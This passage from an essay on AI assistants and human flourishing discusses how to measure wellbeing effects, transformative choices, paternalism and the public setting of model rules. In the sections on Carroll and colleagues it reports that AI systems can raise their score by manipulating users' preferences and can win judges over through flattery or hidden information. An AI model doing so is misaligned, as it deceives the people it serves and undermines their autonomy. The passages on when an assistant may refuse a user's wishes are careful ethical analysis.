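where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1, about the size of the fall in loneliness after two weeks without ChatGPT, requires 1,600 people in each group. If a third of participants drop out over two years, the researchers must recruit 2,400 per group. They should also try to survey those who stop using the assistant, since users who leave unhappy would otherwise disappear from the results.

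This design would still miss collective effects. If one assistant keeps people at home and the choir closes, singers in every group lose it, so comparing the groups would not reveal the loss. To detect such effects, researchers would have to assign assistants to whole towns and survey a random sample of residents, including those who never use AI. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 100 residents surveyed per town and 2 per cent of the variation in wellbeing lying between towns, the trial would need about three times as many people as one that assigns individuals, or 48 towns in each group. It would cost far more than any benchmark, but a large AI company or a government could afford it.

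Any model chosen at the start would be badly out of date after two years, so the researchers could give every group with an assistant the newest model as it came out, trained according to that group's approach. They would then be testing the approach instead of a single product. They would also learn which early signs, such as feeling more competent after a month, predicted how people were doing at the end. Developers could use those signs to improve later models, as long as someone kept checking that the predictions still held.

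## Who decides what is good for a person, and when is help paternalism?

Someone might write down their aims when they start using an AI assistant and, two years later, be glad to have given them up, even though the prospect would have appalled them at the start. Researchers who want to score the assistant must decide whether to rely on the person's earlier or later judgment. An assistant that is meant to do what its user wants must make the same decision.

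### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says that you will love it, but that only vampires can understand why. You can't find out beforehand what being a vampire is like. You can't rely much on your friend's advice either, because the bite may have changed what your friend wants.

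Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way and also changes what you care about. Having a first child, emigrating and joining the army can all be transformative.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to have a child. It can explain the drawbacks and report how other parents feel. Paul agrees that people should gather such evidence, but thinks they can't learn from it what being a parent would be like for them. If their decision depends on that, the assistant can't follow their informed preferences, because they can learn what they need to know only by having the child.

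According to a review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul suggests that people facing a life-changing choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, even if it turns out not to be good. This gives people a way to decide, but an assistant can't use it to work out which decision would serve them better.

Asking people afterwards may not settle whether a policy helped them. A common liberal test is whether it made them better off by their own lights. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy with whichever option they took. For example, someone who is glad to have had a child might also have been glad of the freedom of not having one. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare may sometimes show which option is better,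 though such different goods are hard to compare.

### Which Alice should the assistant serve?

Paul's problem gets harder when the adviser also helps cause the change. Developers usually represent a person's preferences as a reward function, which scores each of the AI's actions, and assume that the function stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's state includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change the person's state, so the AI can raise its score either by pleasing the person or by making them easier to please.

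Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

Suppose that Alice is either careful or relaxed about food, and starts out careful. Each month for three months, the assistant chooses one of three options: healthy meals, healthy meals with reassurance that she worries too much, or fast food. Healthy meals alone leave her as she is. Either of the other options makes her relaxed from the next month on, and she then stays relaxed. Careful Alice and relaxed Alice score a month of each option as follows.

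| What the assistant does for a month | Careful Alice's score | Relaxed Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy meals | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy meals with reassurance | 1 | 2 |
| Fast food | −4 | 5 |

The assistant can add up the three months in at least three ways. It can score every month as Alice would have at the start, score every month as she would at the end, or score each month as she does at the time. If R is the reward function and a the assistant's action, the totals are

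earlier self = R_start(a₁) + R_start(a₂) + R_start(a₃)

later self = R_end(a₁) + R_end(a₂) + R_end(a₃)

each moment's self = R₁(a₁) + R₂(a₂) + R₃(a₃)

| Plan for three months | Earlier self | Later self | Each moment's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy meals throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One month of reassurance, then fast food | −7 | 12 | 11 |
| Fast food throughout | −12 | 15 | 6 |

A different plan scores highest in each column. At the start, Alice wants healthy meals throughout. If the assistant serves fast food throughout, by the end she approves of every month, including the first, which she hated at the time. Scoring each month as it happens favours the most calculating plan, in which the assistant gently persuades her before serving her what she would otherwise have refused.

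Current training methods resemble all three, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the match is approximate. Recommender systems that maximise long-term engagement count each click when it happens, so they serve the person's self at each moment. Judges compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, which is closer to serving the later self. This rewards the chatbot for winning the judge over by flattery or by hiding information. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains an AI on them serves the earlier self.

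Serving only a person's earlier self is less safe than it may look. A therapy chatbot that did this would keep encouraging whatever unhealthy ways of thinking a patient arrived with. Serving only the earlier self can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

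We can't tell from the numbers which self should count. Suppose careful Alice is recovering from an eating disorder, and "fast food" stands for ordinary dinners with friends. The table would stay the same, but most people would now side with relaxed Alice. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence look sinister or kind.

They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Making the AI ignore the future, for instance, removes some reasons to manipulate people but not all, since clickbait works immediately. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as having no AI. If having no assistant scores 0 with both Alices, serving healthy meals throughout passes this test, with scores of 6 and 0. Reassurance every month also passes,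 with 3 and 6, so the rule would still let the assistant talk Alice out of her resolution as long as it kept cooking vegetables. In other cases, such as when someone hates conspiracy theories but would love them once converted, the only plan that neither self objects to is doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because teachers and friends often help people who are changing in ways that most of us find acceptable, even though people have no theory of how to do this.

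### Penalising changes that nobody asked for

An earlier proposal avoids having to say which changes are good. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from changes that seem fairly safe and penalise a recommender for straying from them. A company would first train a model on past data to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. It would then compare those changes with two benchmarks: the preferences users started with, and the ones they would develop if the feed were random. The recommender maximises the sum of three scores,

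total = value to current preferences + value to starting preferences + value to random-feed preferences

so it gains little by turning users into people who love what their former selves would have disliked.

The team tested this on simulated users. Certain tastes made their choices more predictable, which made the users easier to please. The table shows average total scores for three recommenders.

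| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Looks ahead, with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The recommender in the second row pushed users towards the same taste. Users engaged with it more than with the other recommenders, although they would have got nothing from their new choices before their tastes changed. The penalty largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalty still worked when the team trained the recommender on a learned model of the users instead of the simulated users themselves.

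The researchers built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real feeds may reward it less. The method also assumes that the company knows how people's preferences lead to their choices, and has data from varied enough recommenders to predict the effect of a new one. The most doubtful assumption is that a random feed shows how people would have changed without any recommender. For an AI assistant, there is no obvious equivalent of a random feed, because someone without that assistant would get advice from friends, books or another company's AI.

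Even a perfect version of this penalty would discourage good influence. Someone who takes up Italian to read menus and ends up loving Dante has moved far from their starting preferences. Such a penalty suits a feed, whose users rarely ask it to change them, but it would severely limit a tutor.

### Letting people name who they want to become

One partial answer, from Joel Lehman, is to let readers name an aim, such as appreciating *Ulysses*. He also suggested to Filan that a system could describe possible futures, such as how a certain book might affect the reader. He called these ideas only a first approximation of something that might be acceptable.

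Describing possible futures to someone helps most when the facts are ordinary, such as "Most people who start this course drop out by March," which anyone can use. If Paul is right, a description can convey only part of what a transformative choice would be like. The people who can describe the new life are also often those who embraced it, so a fair forecast would include accounts from people who tried it and left. Writing the forecast also gives an assistant power, since it can steer its user by describing one future more vividly than another.

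Letting people name their aims gives them more control. But they can name only changes they can already imagine, and a social media feed may have given them those aims, as X's algorithm seems to have influenced whom its users followed. People may also approve of each small step towards becoming someone they would once have rejected. Filan thought the ideal would be to discuss such changes with your future self. Lehman replied that a child who wanted to be an astronaut might find their adult life boring, which doesn't show that the adult went wrong.

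When a user names an aim, the ethics of helping them change, because the assistant then has permission to push them toward it. Philosophers use the story of Odysseus to ask how far such permission goes.

### Help you asked for

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never merely for that person's own good. In his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin identifies two arguments behind Mill's principle. The first is that people know their own circumstances best, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. This supports only a presumption against interfering, which fails whenever an outsider does know better, as an AI with years of records about a person often may. The second is that choosing one's own way of life is valuable even when one chooses badly, and an outsider's better information does not weaken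 this argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the one interfering believes the person will be better off. If a lonely user asks for reminders about choir practice, the reminders aren't paternalism, because the user consented. If an assistant secretly gave duller answers after midnight to get a game player to go to bed, that would be paternalism.

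The "consented guidance" of positive alignment relies on the same distinction. Laukkonen and colleagues also ask when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of the user's long-term good, but leave the question open. Two cases show how hard the question is.

The first is a user who takes back an earlier commitment. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to go to them. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse to release him even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against.

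Alice's instruction resembles Odysseus's, but his guarded against one known danger for a short time, while hers tells the assistant to refuse unhealthy food permanently. Since she gave it, her doctor may have changed the advice, or it may be her birthday. The assistant can't always tell whether she is tempted or has reconsidered, but it can ask her in advance how she wants to be able to cancel the instruction. If she chooses to have cancellations take effect the next morning, a craving at 10 p.m. will usually have passed by then, while a considered change of mind will not. The assistant should also give her new wish less weight if its own reassurance helped produce it. Even a firm refusal would barely restrict her, as long as she can order the pizza herself.

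The second case is a user in crisis, who may never have asked for protection. Suppose someone who has always told the assistant to follow their instructions says one night that they want to die, and asks for help. Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. Soft paternalists accept only this much, while hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, since any of us can become depressed, we would probably all agree to short-term interventions that prevent suicide and give us a chance of treatment.

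On either view, the assistant may refuse, keep talking, and urge the user to contact a crisis line or someone they trust. It rarely needs to decide between the two views, because it can seldom tell from a conversation whether the wish is settled. Alerting someone else without permission is more serious. It might save a life, but false alarms would expose private conversations, and people who feared being reported might stop confiding in anyone. Developers could reduce the difficulty by inviting all users, while they are well, to name someone the assistant may contact. Users who named someone would have agreed to the alert in advance, as in the first case.

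### Is it enough to be able to say no?

Most influence is milder than a refusal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call it a nudge when someone arranges people's options to make a good choice more likely, without forbidding any of them. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level. Sunstein and Thaler add that something has to go at eye level, so a canteen can't avoid influencing its customers. An AI assistant can't avoid influencing its users either, because it has to mention one option first.

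Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that whether to nudge people, compel them or leave them alone depends on whether they make mistakes and how much they differ. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the case for compulsion is stronger. If people differ, nudges are often better, because people can ignore one that doesn't suit them. If people differ but are well informed and unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone.

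AI can give each person a different nudge. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "Choice Engines" that would help people correct for biases and missing information, including those that lead them to harm their future selves. Users could always choose something else. He warns that self-interested companies might use such systems to exploit people's biases, and wants legal safeguards.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that being able to opt out is not enough. It points to Mill's view that our powers of judgment, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". Someone who accepts the engine's advice on cars, jobs and medical treatment for ten years may do well at every step but lose the ability to tell when the advice is bad. The reply cites a study in which school students who used ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice work and 17 per cent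 worse in exams taken without it.

People already leave many decisions to doctors and accountants without losing their judgment, and someone who spends less time comparing insurance policies may have more time for choices they care about. The students' exam results also concern a skill they were supposed to be learning, whereas nobody needs to get better at choosing insurance. The objection is much stronger when people delegate decisions about what to value.

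A harder objection to answer, from the Cosmos Institute, is that a Choice Engine has to classify each preference as a bias or a real taste, because it aims at what users would choose without their biases. If it treats a love of late nights as a bias and its user gradually comes to agree, the user will feel more rational and the engine will record a success. This is Alice's problem again, even though the user can decline at every stage. An assistant could at least tell users which of their wishes it is treating as mistakes, so that they can object while they still disagree.

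### Fair rules for people who disagree

Millions of people with different ideas of a good life use the same few models, so somebody has to set the defaults. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose choosing principles through a fair process instead of trying to discover which values are true. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

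Suppose 100 people vote on how an assistant should treat users who chat with it every night. It could leave them alone, mention the habit once a week, or limit the chats.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Leave alone | Mention | Limit |
| 35 | Limit | Mention | Leave alone |
| 25 | Mention | Leave alone | Limit |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the assistant leaves people alone. If the winner must beat every other option head-to-head, the assistant mentions the habit, because that option beats leaving people alone 60 to 40 and beats limits 65 to 35. If a change needs 75 votes against each alternative, the developer's existing rule stays. All three procedures are defensible, and each reflects a judgment about how much protection minorities and existing rules deserve.

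This is still better than arguing about which option is right. People who will never agree about nightly chats may agree on how to vote, and those who lose can try again.

A model can also leave some disagreements open. Laukkonen and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. If a user asks whether to move a parent into a care home, the model could present the whole range of defensible answers, answer from a perspective the user has picked, or vary its answers to match the range of opinion in the population. The third would suit a simulated opinion poll, but it would make for strange advice, because the answer a user got would depend partly on chance.

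### Asking the public

Developers have begun to ask the public what rules their models should follow. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the main attempts, including Collective Constitutional AI. For that project, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic and recruited about 1,000 people chosen to reflect the population's demographic mix. The participants drafted principles on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and the team trained a language model on those principles. The model showed less bias on several social measures and did as well as before on standard tests.

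The same organisation ran an exercise for OpenAI in 2023, in which about as many people ranked the risks of AI. They worried about misuse and about relying on AI too much, and wanted regulation. OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec and changed parts of it where the two differed. It rejected some proposals it considered too risky, including allowing erotica and user-tailored political content.

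Public input changed a model's training in one company's project and a published rulebook in the other's. But less bias doesn't show that the public's principles were wise or that people would accept them as legitimate. A worldwide survey of this size also includes few people from any one country. Neither company directly asked the public what a good life is or which abilities an AI should help people develop, and Laukkonen and colleagues want future projects to include these questions.

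OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt. It may have been right to refuse those two proposals, since a majority can want something dangerous. But if a company is free to ignore people's advice, it is only consulting them, and the decision remains its own. OpenAI could give them more power and still keep some vetoes, for example by publishing in advance the grounds on which it may refuse a proposal and letting an outside body judge whether a refusal meets them.

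### Many centres of oversight

Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that any single process can define flourishing for everyone. Defining it requires local knowledge and involves personal trade-offs, so they expect a central definition to end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They contrast their approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values".

They would divide the work among many groups. Local groups, professions and citizens' assemblies would write their own sets of values, which developers could add to a general model. Online communities would set the strictness and personality of the agents they host, much as moderators set rules for a forum. Parents might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Governments would state broad goals and license private regulators to check whether models meet them. Anyone unhappy with a group's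 version could leave and start another.

This would spread power more widely than a single rulebook does, and it would let people compare results. But it depends on the companies that build the general models, because a community can adjust only what the developer allows, and its package inherits whatever the model has already learned. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore expect most experiments to use models that anyone can download and modify, and they want the general models to differ from one another.

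Smaller groups can be paternalistic too, and a strict community may steer its members more forcefully than any company would. The freedom to leave protects adults who have somewhere else to go, but not a child whose parents chose the homeschooling package. Some protections, such as access to outside information and a way to ask for help, would have to apply whatever the community prefers.

Letting each community choose can also recreate the collective problem on a larger scale. If ten communities replace the ten users on the booking site, each still gains from its own agents' behaviour and loses more from everyone else's. Großmann argues more generally that a well-aligned group can still cause harm when it deals with other groups and institutions. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger and propose arbitration between agents with different values, shared technical standards, and teams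 that monitor agents' behaviour. Whoever ran these would need authority over communities that had not chosen them.

Using such authority is not always paternalism. Dworkin considers a law that limits everyone to forty hours of work a week. If workers want shorter hours but each gains by working longer than the others, the law gives them what they want but can't get alone. A campus-wide ban on TikTok would do the same for students who would pay to have everyone quit. But a large minority of student users would not have paid for that. The ban would restrict them mainly for other people's benefit, so under Mill's principle its supporters would have to show that students who keep using the app harm those who would rather leave.
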